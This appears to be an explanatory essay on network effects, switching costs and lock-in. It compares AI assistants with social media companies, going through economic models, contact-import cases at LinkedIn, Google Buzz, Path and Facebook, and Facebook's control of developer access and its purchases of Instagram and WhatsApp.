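# Network effects and lock-in as business strategies for AI platforms, compared with those of social media companies

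## How network effects, switching costs and defaults keep users in place

Lock-in occurs when people stay with a product they would otherwise leave, because switching is too expensive or too much trouble, or because the people they deal with still use it. Economists began to model it seriously in the 1980s, with telephones, computers and bank accounts in mind. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) lists IBM, Kodak and Microsoft among the companies whose antitrust cases depended partly on lock-in. Facebook (now Meta) and Google later faced similar questions about how they had kept their large shares of social networking and search.

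AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI. Like social media companies, the companies that offer them can ask for a user's address book, store personal data and preinstall their product on phones. How well this keeps users in place depends on whether they stay because their friends use the same app, because it stores their personal history or because it came with the phone. A rival has to overcome each of these in a different way.

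### Direct and indirect network effects

A product has a direct network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. For example, a person alone on a messaging app has nobody to write to. An indirect network effect works through a second group. More owners of a games console attract more game developers, whose games attract more owners. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes both kinds, using the telephone and the personal computer as examples. It also discusses foreign cars, which sold slowly at first because buyers knew that few garages could service them.

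"Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility" (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models a consumer as willing to pay *r + v(y)* for a product, where *r* is what the product is worth to that person if no one else uses it, and *v(y)* is the extra value when *y* people use it. Consumers have to choose before they know *y*, so they go by the number they expect. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, which leads it to dominate. With the same products and costs, different expectations can leave several firms in the market.

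When people choose one after another, the market tips, meaning that past a certain point it moves towards one dominant provider by its own momentum. If the first few members of a sports club happen to pick one chat app, everybody in the club will soon be on it. Klemperer points out that early users' preferences therefore count for more than later users'. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, though economists still dispute whether any rival layout was much better.

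Whether a network effect protects one company depends on interoperability, the ability of users or software on one service to work with those on another. Telephone customers can call people who use a different phone company, so all phone companies share the network effect. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even where it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even where it would harm society.

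### Switching costs, defaults and bundles

A switching cost is the money, effort or loss involved in changing provider. Klemperer's examples are the paperwork of moving a bank account, the time needed to learn a new computer program, and the free flights a frequent flyer gives up by changing airline. In each case the customer has put time, effort or money into dealing with one seller and would have to do so again with the next.

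*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes switching costs, which tie together one person's purchases over time, from network effects, which tie together the purchases of different people. Both make a customer worth more to a company later than on the first day, so companies compete hard for new customers and earn the money back afterwards, as with cheap printers and expensive ink. Klemperer calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. It is also known as "invest then harvest", a pattern that *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) traces to a 1988 article by Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro.

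In the simplest models, this does not harm customers, because the early bargain exactly offsets the later high price. Farrell and Klemperer think the outcome is usually worse. For example, buyers choose too fancy a printer and then print too little, and each company charges its own customers high prices instead of competing for its rivals' customers. But switching costs can also help newcomers. A large company that must charge old and new customers the same price tends to keep that price high, which leaves room for a newcomer to win people who are not yet attached to any company. Klemperer conceded in 2005 that there was little convincing empirical evidence on whether switching costs raise profits, though the few laboratory experiments suggested that they do. A free service has no price to raise, but it can profit from locked-in users by showing more advertising or demanding more personal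 data.

A default is the product or setting that a user gets without choosing, like the ringtone on a new phone. Changing it may take seconds, so it hardly counts as a switching cost, but it keeps users who never compare the alternatives. Bundling means supplying one product or permission together with another so that the user cannot easily take only one. A television package, for example, may include sports channels that a household doesn't want. Farrell and Klemperer note that bundling, switching costs and network effects all make companies compete over something larger than a single sale. A rival has to win the whole package, years of a customer's business, or a whole group of friends. Defaults and bundles work without network effects, so a company whose product has none can still use them.

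### Two messaging apps

Users can stay on a worse app even when they would all be better off moving together. Suppose everyone has 100 friends, and a user's benefit from an app is its quality plus 0.05 for each friend on it. App A has a quality of 3 and all the friends, so it is worth 3 + 5 = 8. App B has a quality of 5 but no friends, so it is worth 5. Anyone who moves alone drops from 8 to 5, so nobody moves alone. If everyone moved, each of them would get 5 + 5 = 10.

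When a share *m* of a user's friends has moved from App A to App B, App B is worth 5 + 5*m* to the user and App A is worth 8 − 5*m*. The user gains by moving once *m* is above 0.3, or 30% of friends. If the effort of moving takes away 1 point, the threshold rises to 40%.

| Friends who have moved | App A is worth | App B is worth | App B, after a switching cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
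| 20 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 30 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 100 | 3 | 10 | 9 |

Both ends of the table are stable because nobody gains by switching alone. Once everyone is on App B, for example, a person who goes back alone gets 3 instead of 10. Which app people end up on therefore depends on where they started and what they expect others to do, and it may not be the better one.

The company behind App A could therefore let the app's quality fall from 3 almost to 0 before a user acting alone would do better by leaving. Within that range, it could add advertisements or adopt privacy terms that users dislike, and they would stay even though they were worse off.

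A group of five friends might manage to agree to move together, but Klemperer is pessimistic about larger groups. People may scatter across several networks, or each may expect the others to stick with whichever company did well in the past. Agreements to move if others do are possible in theory, but he found them uncommon in practice. A new app can make coordination easier by showing newcomers which of their friends have already joined, but this requires data on who their friends are.

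### Metcalfe's law and the value of a connection

The example treats all 100 friends as equally valuable. Metcalfe's law, the best-known formula about networks, does the same for everyone in a network. It puts the network's value in proportion to the square of its number of users. The reasoning is that each of *n* members can connect to *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 45 for 10 members and 4,950 for 100.

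Robert Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking system, used the idea on a sales slide in about 1980. Metcalfe (2006) recalled in *Metcalfe’s Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* that the slide was meant to persuade early customers to build networks big enough to be useful. If each of *n* connections costs *C*, the total cost is *Cn*. If the network's value is *An*², value overtakes cost when *n* reaches *C*/*A*, which he called critical mass. George Gilder named the idea Metcalfe’s law in *Forbes* in 1993, and people used it to justify high valuations during the internet boom.

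But most possible connections in a large network are worth very little, because most members are strangers to one another. In an email to colleagues, *FYI* (Odlyzko, 2005), the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko announced a refutation of Metcalfe's law that he had written with Benjamin Tilly. The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005) quotes them as locating the error in the assumption that "all connections or all groups are equally valuable". They proposed that value grows like *n* log *n* instead. If two separate networks of 1,048,576 members each join, Metcalfe's law implies that their total value doubles, while *n* log *n* implies a rise of 5%. Odlyzko and Tilly returned to the argument with Bob Briscoe in a magazine article. *Metcalfe's Law overestimates value* (2006), a blog post with excerpts from the article, quotes them calling the law "dangerously influential".

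If a person's second closest contact is worth half as much to them as the closest, the third a third as much, and so on, the total value of their contacts grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of contacts. Under this assumption, 100 contacts are together worth about 5.2 times as much as the closest one, and 1,000 contacts about 7.5 times as much. Katz and Shapiro made a similar assumption in their 1985 model, in which each extra user adds less value than the one before.

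Metcalfe fairly replied that his critics had not tested their formula on real networks either. But he also called his law "a vision thing", said it applied mostly to small networks near critical mass, and conceded that the value of each connection might fall as a network grows. These concessions leave little reason to assume that the value of a network with a billion members grows with the square of its membership.

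The two-app example also changes when some friends matter more than others. If the 100 friends are still worth 5 points in total, but that value is divided according to the ranking above, the three closest friends account for 35% of it. A user then gains by moving once those three have moved, or once the closest four have if the switching cost is 1 point. Each of the three also has close friends to wait for, so the network as a whole may still keep its users. But a close-knit group can leave a huge network more easily than the network's size suggests.

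### A chatbot used alone

If the value of friends is zero, as for someone who uses a chatbot alone to draft letters or fix code, App A is worth 3 and App B is worth 5. The user switches if this 2-point gap in quality is greater than the switching cost, so they would switch at a cost of 1 but not at 2.5. Nobody has to wait for enough friends to move or guess what others will do, so App B can win customers one at a time.

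*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites a prediction by Bommasani and colleagues that the market for foundation models, the large models on which chatbots run, may not concentrate as other information markets do. Their reasons were that switching costs are low, network effects are minimal and rival models quickly become about equally capable. Data on how often paying customers change chatbots can be used to test whether switching costs are low.

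So far each user has picked one app, but in practice many people multihome, meaning they use two or more competing services at the same time. Suppose a user of App A also installs App B, enjoys its better quality, and still reaches old friends through App A. The pair could be worth as much as 5 + 5 = 10, less the nuisance of running two apps. If the nuisance takes away 1 point, the result is 9, which beats the 8 from App A alone even if no friends have moved, so nobody has to lose touch with friends to be the first to try App B. Users may still keep App A, because dropping it saves the 1 point of nuisance but loses 0.05 for every friend who is not on App B. Dropping it is worthwhile only when fewer than 20 friends are missing from App B.

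Multihoming, or using competing products side by side, also weakens the chatbot result. A person can take coding questions to a new assistant and keep the old one, with its saved conversations, for letters. Because this avoids the full switching cost, even a small advantage in quality can draw away part of the person's use, but a better chatbot may win only that part. A company that wants lock-in therefore has a motive to make using two products awkward.

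### Learning across users and learning about one user

A chatbot company can't rely on users' friends to keep them on its service, but it might be able to rely on data. In a data feedback loop, usage produces data that improves the product for everyone, which brings more usage. In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) distinguish this from learning about an individual user, which people often confuse with it. Google Maps learns across users, since each driver's phone helps predict traffic for all the others. Google's Nest thermostat mostly learns about one user, and data about one household's bedtime doesn't improve the product for the neighbours.

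When a product learns about an individual user, it creates a switching cost that grows with use. An AI assistant's memory does this by storing information about a user in order to serve that user better. This is not a network effect, because the benefit to that user does not depend on how many other customers the company has. In the example, the chatbot with a quality of 3 keeps its user against a rival with a quality of 5 once its stored knowledge of that user is worth more than 2 points.

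Hagiu and Wright model price competition between two firms that both learn from data. Each product is worth its standalone quality plus a bonus from data, which grows until there is nothing more to learn. An entrant with less data can overtake the leader if it has more to gain from learning, because it will be willing to sell below cost for a while to win customers. When there is only one kind of learning, the firm that can create the most value over time wins, so the outcome is efficient. The winner earns less when the learning is about individual users. Those customers know they will depend on the firm later, so each has an interest in keeping the rival firm strong, and the winner has to offer them a better price.

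Some products learn both from each user's own history and from the data of all their users. A user with a personal history in one product expects to stay for a while, and so has a reason to choose the product that everyone else will be improving. That brings back the problem of the two messaging apps, even if the product is free and people can leave at any time. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this in search, although a US court has had to examine how much user data adds to search quality. An assistant that remembers its user and also trains on everyone's chats would fit the same description.

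In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright (2021) expect data to protect a company less than a network of users does. A challenger can buy data or write better algorithms, but it has no substitute for a missing crowd of users. The benefit of more data also often runs out early. In speech recognition, better AI and public datasets had already removed most of the advantage of having one's own customer data. Customers rarely think about how much a product will improve if others join. The company also has to keep working to turn data into a better product, whereas the classified-ads site Craigslist keeps its buyers and sellers even when competing sites have better features. In *Could the GPT Store Turn ChatGPT into a Platform Powerhouse?*, Hagiu and Wright (2025) applied this reasoning to OpenAI and concluded that ChatGPT probably cannot rely on data network effects to dominate. They saw more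 potential in cross-side network effects, their term for indirect network effects.

Their model also points to drawbacks in two popular remedies, data sharing and privacy rules. If regulators force the leader to share its data, an entrant may compete less hard for customers because it expects to get the data anyway. Privacy rules that slow everyone's learning do the most harm to the firm with the most left to learn. Whether consumers gain overall depends on the details of the market, so neither result is a general argument against such rules.

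AI may itself reduce some switching costs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that lock-in disappears if it came only from the work of moving files and settings between systems and software can now do that work cheaply. On this account, users are still locked in if they cannot export their history or if the people they transact with refuse to move, like the 100 friends on App A. Data portability, the ability to take personal data to another service in usable form, therefore matters a great deal for assistants with memory.

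## Contact-list harvesting by Google Buzz, Path, LinkedIn and Facebook

A new social network is worth little to people who cannot find their friends on it, so the company running it needs to know who those friends are. Most people already keep a list in their phone or email address book. Contact import means uploading that address book to a service, which matches the entries against its accounts. The service uses the matches to build a social graph, a record of who knows or is connected to whom. LinkedIn and Facebook both used contact import to recruit members, and ChatGPT now offers it too.

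### From an address book to new members

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, had more than 200 million users when a group of them sued it in 2013 over its sign-up process. Lucy Koh, the federal judge in the case, went through that process screen by screen in *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2014). For someone with a Gmail account, it worked like this:

1. After asking for a name, email address, password and job details, LinkedIn showed a page headed "Grow your network on LinkedIn", with the email address already filled in. Clicking "Continue" led to a Google page that asked whether LinkedIn could have the user's "Google Contacts".
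2. If the user clicked "Allow", LinkedIn collected the contacts' addresses and compared them with the addresses its members had registered.
3. LinkedIn then listed the contacts who were already members, with a ticked box beside each, so that one click added them all. The example before the court had 218 of them.
4. The next page, "Why not invite some people?", listed everyone else, again with every box ticked. There were 1,132 people in the example, and only the first ten were visible without scrolling. If the user clicked "Add to Network", LinkedIn emailed all of them in the user's name, asking to add them to "my professional network".
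5. LinkedIn sent a reminder to anyone who had not joined after a week, and another a week later. The users who sued said that it also kept the addresses indefinitely.

The list could include more than a thousand people because Gmail added an address to a user's contacts whenever the user replied or forwarded a message to it. Those contacts could include a landlord or a former employer as well as friends.

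Arithmetic shows why a network would want to email all of a member's contacts. Suppose each new member's invitations bring in *k* further members on average, and each of those brings in *k* more. If *k* is below 1, one original member leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) members, which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 5 when it is 0.8. If *k* is 1 or more, the network grows by itself until it runs short of people to invite. A member who invites 1,132 people reaches a *k* of 1 if only one of them (0.09%) joins. If reminders persuaded three more people in every 10,000 to join, they would raise *k* by about 0.34 for a member with that many contacts.

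In its annual report for 2012, LinkedIn said its membership had "grown virally" through members' invitations, which let it build its brand with "relatively low marketing costs", according to the users' complaint as Koh quotes it. The case ended before trial, so no court measured how many people joined because of an invitation or a reminder.

Networks also benefit from keeping contact details that match no account. If Ana and Ben both upload Carla's phone number, the network can suggest them both to Carla on the day she joins, even if she uploads nothing herself. In the earlier example of two messaging apps, a user gained by moving once 30 of 100 friends had moved. Stored contacts let the new app show people that their friends have joined, so they don't have to ask around.

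Contact import helps a network gain users more than keep them, since a rival can ask users for the same address books. It contributes to lock-in indirectly, by helping the network reach the size at which people stay because their friends are there. After that, members connect on the network with people who were never in their address books, and a rival cannot get those connections by asking for access to Gmail.

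### People who never signed up

When a user clicks "Allow", the network gets the contact details of everyone in their address book, including people who have refused to join. Suppose 50 users have a woman's phone number, and each has a 10% chance of uploading their contacts. The chance that none of them does so is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If only 20 users have her number, the chance is about 12%.

A company that keeps uploaded contacts can build a shadow profile, a record of somebody who has no account. Several people's address books may supply the person's name, home address and birthday, and they also show whom the person knows. The company can then use information about those acquaintances to infer facts about the person that nobody uploaded.

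In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (2017), David Garcia tested whether a social network's data on its members could reveal personal information about non-users. He used archived data from Friendster, an early social network that had closed, and treated people who had not yet joined at each stage of its growth as non-users. He then tried to predict their relationship status and sexual orientation from members' profiles and contact lists. He could check his predictions against the profiles these people filled in after they joined.

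The predictions worked because people's friends tend to resemble them, or differ from them in regular ways. They improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists, and each effect strengthened the other. A person's privacy therefore got worse as other people joined, even if that person did nothing. Garcia showed that Friendster could have made such predictions, not that it or any other company did. But his method needed only the kind of data that contact import collects.

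### Contacts taken without a real choice

When Google launched its social network Buzz in 2010, it already ran Gmail, so it didn't have to ask users for their address books. It gave new users a list of people to follow, drawn from those they emailed and chatted with most. Gmail users could choose between "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox". The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in 2011 that Google enrolled some people who had clicked "Nah" in parts of Buzz anyway. It also alleged that Google did not properly tell those who clicked "Sweet!" that their most frequent contacts would become public by default. The "Turn Off Buzz" option did not fully remove people from the network either.

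Facebook had made its users' friend lists public a few months earlier, but those users had at least chosen their friends for a social network, whereas people use email for many other purposes. Google received thousands of complaints, and the FTC noted that the exposed contacts included ex-spouses, patients, students, employers and competitors. The privacy group EPIC pointed out that it was common knowledge how Google had compiled the lists. Anyone looking at a new user's list could therefore tell whom that person wrote to most. Google revised Buzz twice, but EPIC found that it still suggested people from users' frequent contacts.

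The FTC settlement required a comprehensive privacy programme and independent audits every two years for 20 years. It included no fine, although later violations could cost up to $16,000 each. Google separately paid about $8.5 million to settle a class action, with the money going to privacy organisations. Google admitted that the launch "fell short of our usual standards for transparency and user control" (quoted in Search Engine Watch, 2011). The FTC approved the final settlement 4–0. According to WJLTA's *FTC Settlement Over Google Buzz’s Privacy Violations Gets Stamp of Approval* (2011), Google had announced ten days before the order became public that it would close Buzz to concentrate on another social network, Google+. Buzz had started with a social graph for millions of people and lasted less than two years, so a contact list is not enough to make people stay.

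Path, a social network that limited each user to 150 friends, had an "Add Friends" feature in version 2.0 of its iPhone app. The feature gave three options, one of which was to search the user's contacts. The FTC alleged in 2013 that the app uploaded the whole address book whichever option the user picked, on first launch and again whenever the user signed back in. For each contact, Path stored any names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, Facebook and Twitter usernames and dates of birth it found. MediaPost's *Path Settles COPPA Charges For $800,000* (2013) dates the uploads to between November 2011 and February 2012.

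Path paid the $800,000 penalty for collecting data from about 3,000 children under 13 without their parents' consent. It paid no fine for deceiving adults about their address books, though it had to accept privacy assessments every other year for 20 years. The two matters overlapped, since the Justice Department counted more than 3,000 instances in which Path took information from address books on children's devices. Path had deleted the address books it wrongly collected before it settled.

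Facebook's case came to light in 2019. The company had been asking some new users for their email password to verify their address. Reuters' *Facebook 'unintentionally uploaded' email contacts of up to 1.5 million users* (2019) reports that those who entered it saw a message that Facebook was "importing" their contacts, without being asked for permission. Facebook said new users had once been able to verify their address and upload their contacts in one step. According to AppleInsider's *Facebook 'unintentionally' harvested email contacts from 1.5M users*, the company removed that option and the text explaining it in May 2016 but left the upload running.

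Facebook uploaded the email contacts of up to 1.5 million new users over almost three years. It said that it had not shared the contacts with anyone and was deleting them. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, opened an investigation and said that the number of people whose information Facebook had obtained "may be hundreds of millions" (Reuters, *New York probes Facebook over storing email contacts*). That is plausible, since 1.5 million address books with 200 contacts each would hold 300 million entries, although many people would appear more than once. James also said that the upload may have exposed these people to targeted advertising (Larson, 2019, *New York’s A.G. to Investigate Facebook for Unauthorized Collection of Users’ Email*). Later that year, an FTC order barred Facebook from asking new users for the passwords to their email accounts.

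### Who has to agree to an invitation

LinkedIn asked users before it imported their contacts, and Koh ruled that they had agreed to the import and to the first invitation. The request appeared immediately before the import, the "No thanks" button was as large as "Allow", and users had three chances to stop before any emails went out. The users objected that LinkedIn had not told them it would keep the addresses forever. Koh found this irrelevant under the federal wiretapping and stored-communications laws, because any violation would occur when LinkedIn accessed the data.

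But LinkedIn had told users nothing about the reminders, and three screens earlier it had promised not to "email anyone without your permission". Koh thought the reminders could do additional harm because they went only to people who had already ignored an invitation, and who might conclude that the sender was a spammer or could not take a hint. The users also said they could cancel the reminders only by opening each invitation separately, which would take hours for someone with hundreds of contacts.

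Koh allowed the users to sue over the commercial use of their names in the reminders. She reasoned that a friend's recommendation is worth more than an ordinary advertisement, and cited Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg, who had called a trusted referral "the Holy Grail of advertising". Another judge had dismissed a similar complaint about Facebook in 2011. Facebook had told people which of their friends had used its contact-import tool, Friend Finder, and the judge saw no harm in showing users' names to people who were already their friends.

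Facebook's Friend Finder emailed invitations to users' contacts who were not on Facebook, and the consumer federation vzbv spent six years challenging this in court. On 14 January 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the emails were illegal advertising because the recipients had not expressly agreed to them. According to Noerr's *German Federal Court of Justice* (2016), a law firm's summary, it made no difference that users had triggered the emails, because Facebook had supplied the function and its commercial interest outweighed its users' private interest in sending them.

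The court also found that Facebook had misled its users. On the sign-up page, Facebook asked "Are your friends already on Facebook?" without explaining that it would analyse the imported contacts and email those who had not joined. It explained this elsewhere on its site, but the court could not assume that everyone would read the explanation.

The German approach fits the problem better because it requires consent from the person who receives the email and whose address the company holds. In California, a user could agree to the first email on behalf of 1,132 other people. But the German ruling concerned Friend Finder as it worked in 2010, and SKW Schwarz's *"Are your friends already on Facebook?" violates competition law* notes that Facebook had since changed it to let new users choose whom to invite. The case led to an injunction. The €100,000 fine that vzbv's *Landmark judgment of the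 German Federal Court of Justice (BGH)* (2016) also mentions was for a separate matter, Facebook's terms on the use of people's photos and other content.

### Looking up phone numbers in bulk

Contact matching can also expose people to strangers. A service that matches phone numbers has to check whether each number it receives belongs to an account, and it cannot easily distinguish a real address book from a fake one. A program can therefore generate every possible mobile number in a country, upload them in batches as contacts, and keep the ones that match. If the service also returns names and photos, the program can compile a directory of people without their consent.

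Before September 2019, scrapers, who use software to collect data from websites in bulk, gathered data from Facebook using its contact-import tools. In April 2021, details of about 533 million accounts, including names and phone numbers, appeared on a hacking forum. Facebook said that nobody had broken into its systems and that the scrapers had misused a feature meant to help people find their friends. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Facebook's owner, Meta, because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. In November 2022, the commission fined Meta €265 million for failing to build data protection into the design and default settings of its search and contact-import tools.

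Limiting lookups per account helps, but the limit has to be high enough for real address books, such as the one with 1,350 contacts in the LinkedIn example. With a limit of 1,350, someone with 10,000 fake accounts could check 13.5 million numbers.

Even in 2025, WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, had no effective limit on how many phone numbers someone could look up. Gabriel Gegenhuber and colleagues at the University of Vienna reported in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) that they could check more than 100 million numbers an hour without being blocked. At that rate, checking 10 billion possible numbers takes about four days. They found roughly 3.5 billion accounts, more than half of which had a profile photo that anyone could see. Some accounts were in China, where the authorities block WhatsApp and being on a list of its users could be dangerous.

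About half of the phone numbers from the 2021 Facebook leak were still active on WhatsApp, so the old data remained useful to scammers. Meta introduced stricter limits after the researchers reported the problem, and said it had found no evidence that criminals had exploited it. Refusing to upload their own contacts would not have protected WhatsApp users, because the lookups needed only their phone numbers.

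### What users wanted and what the penalties cost

The companies argue that people join a social network to find people they know, and that importing contacts saves them from searching one by one. LinkedIn argued in court that its process existed to benefit users. When the LinkedIn case settled, 86 people filed objections, and 44 of them objected that the case should never have been brought. These 44 were a tiny, self-selected group out of millions, but their objections suggest that not everyone felt wronged.

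This defence justifies matching a user's contacts and showing the 218 who are already members, but it is much weaker for the other 1,132. Some users want to invite a few colleagues, but hardly anyone wants to send three emails to every person they have ever replied to. If LinkedIn had only been trying to help its users, it could have left the boxes unticked and asked before sending reminders. Keeping unmatched addresses may help users find friends who join later, but the people whose addresses are kept have no say in it.

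Koh approved the settlement in a 2016 order in *Perkins et al v. LinkedIn Corporation*. LinkedIn denied any wrongdoing, according to the case's 2015 claim form, but agreed to tell users about the reminders, let them cancel invitations and delete imported contacts, and pay $13 million. The settlement covered about 20.8 million members who had sent invitations to non-members between September 2011 and October 2014, but not people who had only received the emails. LinkedIn paid about 63 cents per covered member. Those who claimed received about $20 each, so at most 650,000 people, or 3% of those covered, can have been paid.

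Some members objected that a California law provides for $750 in damages per person, or $15.6 billion for the whole group. Koh answered that the users might have lost, since they would have had to prove mental harm and persuade the court to let them sue as a group. That is a fair reason to accept a settlement, but it doesn't make $13 million a deterrent. LinkedIn's premium membership cost at least $39.95 a month at the time, so if the invitations and reminders brought in about 27,000 people who each paid for a year, the revenue would have covered the settlement.

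The Irish fine was much larger but came to only about 50 cents per leaked account, and it punished poor protection against scraping rather than the recruitment of members. Path deleted the contacts it had taken without permission, and Facebook said it was doing the same. Deleting contacts prevents further use of the data, but it does not remove the members who had already joined or the connections they had made. By the time the German court ruled against Friend Finder, Facebook had about 1.6 billion monthly users.

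The penalties therefore did little to reverse the growth, at least for LinkedIn and Facebook. Reversing it fairly would have been hard, because LinkedIn would have had to cut connections that members by then wanted to keep. None of the rulings or settlements required that. A rule that applies before a network grows, such as requiring it to discard unmatched contacts immediately, would avoid this problem.

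## Facebook's control of developer access and its purchase of Instagram and WhatsApp

Contact import and invitations helped Facebook build a social graph that other companies wanted to use. With access to it, a new game or photo app could find out which of a user's friends had already joined without asking for the user's address book. Facebook denied access to some apps it saw as rivals. It bought Instagram and WhatsApp, the two it considered the most threatening.

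### Opening the social graph and closing it again

Facebook launched its developer platform around May 2007, according to a complaint by the FTC (2012). It gave outside developers access to its application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software connect to Facebook. With a user's permission, an app could read their friend list and post updates for those friends to see. This produced an indirect network effect, in which Facebook's users attracted developers, whose games and quizzes gave people more reasons to visit.

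MySpace was the larger network at the time, but it did not open to outside developers until 2008. Facebook overtook it in the United States in 2009. News Corp, which had bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005, sold the site for about $35 million in 2011. Facebook had started at Harvard in 2004 and spread from campus to campus before admitting everyone in 2006, so a student's closest friends tended to join at around the same time. Students could join them and still keep their MySpace accounts and the friends they had there. MySpace's cluttered pages and heavy advertising probably also drove people away.

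Facebook gave developers less access as their apps grew. In its 2021 complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook had made access to its APIs conditional on not competing with it. The standard example is Vine, an app for six-second videos that Twitter launched in January 2013, which let new users look for their Facebook friends. On launch day, a Facebook executive, Justin Osofsky, emailed a proposal to cut off Vine's access to friend lists, and Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." A British parliamentary committee published the emails in 2018.

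The emails are better evidence of Facebook's motive than of the damage it did. Vine became popular anyway, and its owner, Twitter, decided to close it in 2016.

Six4Three, a developer, sued Facebook over a broader cut-off. Its *Plaintiffs Fifth Amended Complaint for Injunction and Damages* alleges that Zuckerberg decided in 2012 to put many developers out of business by restricting access to the full friends list and other data. Facebook defended the restrictions on privacy grounds. This was a valid concern, because an app that could read data about a user's friends obtained information on people who had never installed it. About 300,000 people installed one personality quiz, and its developer gathered data on up to 87 million people. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

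A privacy rule should apply to every app, but Facebook cut off Vine on the day it launched because of who owned it and what the app did. The parliamentary committee also found that some companies, including Airbnb and Netflix, kept fuller access to data about users' friends after Facebook had withdrawn it from most developers.

Facebook dropped its rule against competing apps in December 2018. In 2021, James Boasberg, the federal judge in the FTC's case against the company, held that US law generally lets a company refuse to give rivals access to its platform. He also held that Facebook's 2013 decisions to cut off rivals were too old to justify an injunction. Companies that make AI assistants now set access rules for developers too, and Meta has barred rival assistants from WhatsApp.

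### Buying Instagram and WhatsApp

Instagram, a photo-sharing app for phones, launched in October 2010, while Facebook was still struggling to make a good mobile photo app. According to an internal comparison from April 2012, included in the FTC's trial slides, Instagram's users uploaded about 5 million photos a day, compared with 20 million on Facebook's iPhone app, but gave almost as many likes (50 million compared with 56 million).

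In February 2012 Mark Zuckerberg discussed in an email whether Facebook should buy companies such as Instagram to "neutralize a potential competitor". Normally this is a poor reason to buy a company, because another competitor can take its place. He thought it made more sense for social products because of their network effects. If Facebook owned the app that people already used for sharing photos, a later imitator would start without their friends on it. In the meantime Facebook could build the same features into its own product, so it would really be buying "time". Less than an hour later he sent a second email saying he had not meant that the aim was to prevent competition. Facebook announced the purchase of Instagram that April, for $1 billion.

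According to talking points for an investor call that May, Facebook was hard to compete with because "your friends are all here" and because users had made an investment in their identity and network that was "hard to leave behind". The first reason is a direct network effect, and the second is a switching cost.

WhatsApp built its social graph from the phone numbers in users' address books, so Facebook could not stop its growth by closing an API. In February 2013 Zuckerberg saw a big risk that a messaging app for small groups might become a broader social network. KakaoTalk, Line and WeChat were already doing this in Asia, and he wanted Facebook to refuse their advertisements because he considered the lost revenue immaterial compared with the risk. That August he worried that WhatsApp might "tip markets like the US", where most people still sent ordinary text messages.

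Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp in February 2014, or about $41 for each of WhatsApp's 460 million monthly users. A financial expert for the FTC put the price at about 11% of Facebook's market value. WhatsApp had only 13 million monthly users in the United States, but it was adding about 50,000 a day there, and at that rate would add 18 million in a year. Its founders disliked advertising, so it might never have become the social network that Zuckerberg feared.

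In the month of the Instagram deal, Zuckerberg advised canceling a group of projects that included a Facebook camera app. The FTC cited this advice as evidence that the purchases harmed users, along with a later instruction not to run promotions that suggested trying Instagram instead of Facebook. Both are signs that the two apps stopped competing. But Instagram grew enormously with Facebook's money and engineers, and nobody can know how it would have done alone.

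### The market that decided the case

The FTC had let both purchases go ahead. But in December 2020 it sued to break Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp into separate companies, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell recounts. Judge Boasberg dismissed the first complaint because it gave too little support for the claim that Facebook was a monopoly, but he let a fuller version proceed in 2022. The trial, held in spring 2025, lasted more than six weeks.

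Having a monopoly is not illegal in the United States, so the FTC had to prove both that Meta had monopoly power and that it had kept this power by means other than offering a better product. The FTC said that Meta dominated "personal social networking", meaning apps people use to keep up with friends and family. The only other apps in this market were Snapchat and the little-used MeWe. By the FTC's figures, Meta had 85% of the time people spent on these apps in 2022. Meta's share is about 30% if TikTok and YouTube are included.

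Courts usually draw a market's boundary with the hypothetical monopolist test. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Boasberg explains the test with pencils. If a company that made every pencil could profitably charge about 5% more than the competitive price, pencils are a market. If too many people would switch to pens for that to be profitable, the market includes pens as well.

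Facebook and Instagram are free, so the equivalent question is whether their owner could profitably make them about 5% worse, for example by adding advertisements. Suppose it shows 5% more advertisements per hour and earns the same amount from each. Its advertising revenue falls if users cut their time by more than 4.8%, because 1.05 × 0.952 is about 1. Users could cut their time by that much without quitting, just by opening TikTok a little more often instead.

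### What people did when an app cost more or disappeared

Nobody had run that 5% test, so the parties argued over other evidence. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, recruited 6,000 people and tracked their phones for four weeks. He then paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, while a control group got a fixed payment. The first group cut its use by about two-thirds.

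YouTube received more of the freed time than any other app, but people already spend a lot of time on YouTube. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its usual share of the person's phone time. A ratio of 1 means the app gained its usual share, and a ratio of 2 means it gained twice that.

| App that gained time | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
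|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The FTC counted Snapchat as a direct rival, but it ranked below both apps the agency had left out. Boasberg considered this experiment the best single piece of evidence.

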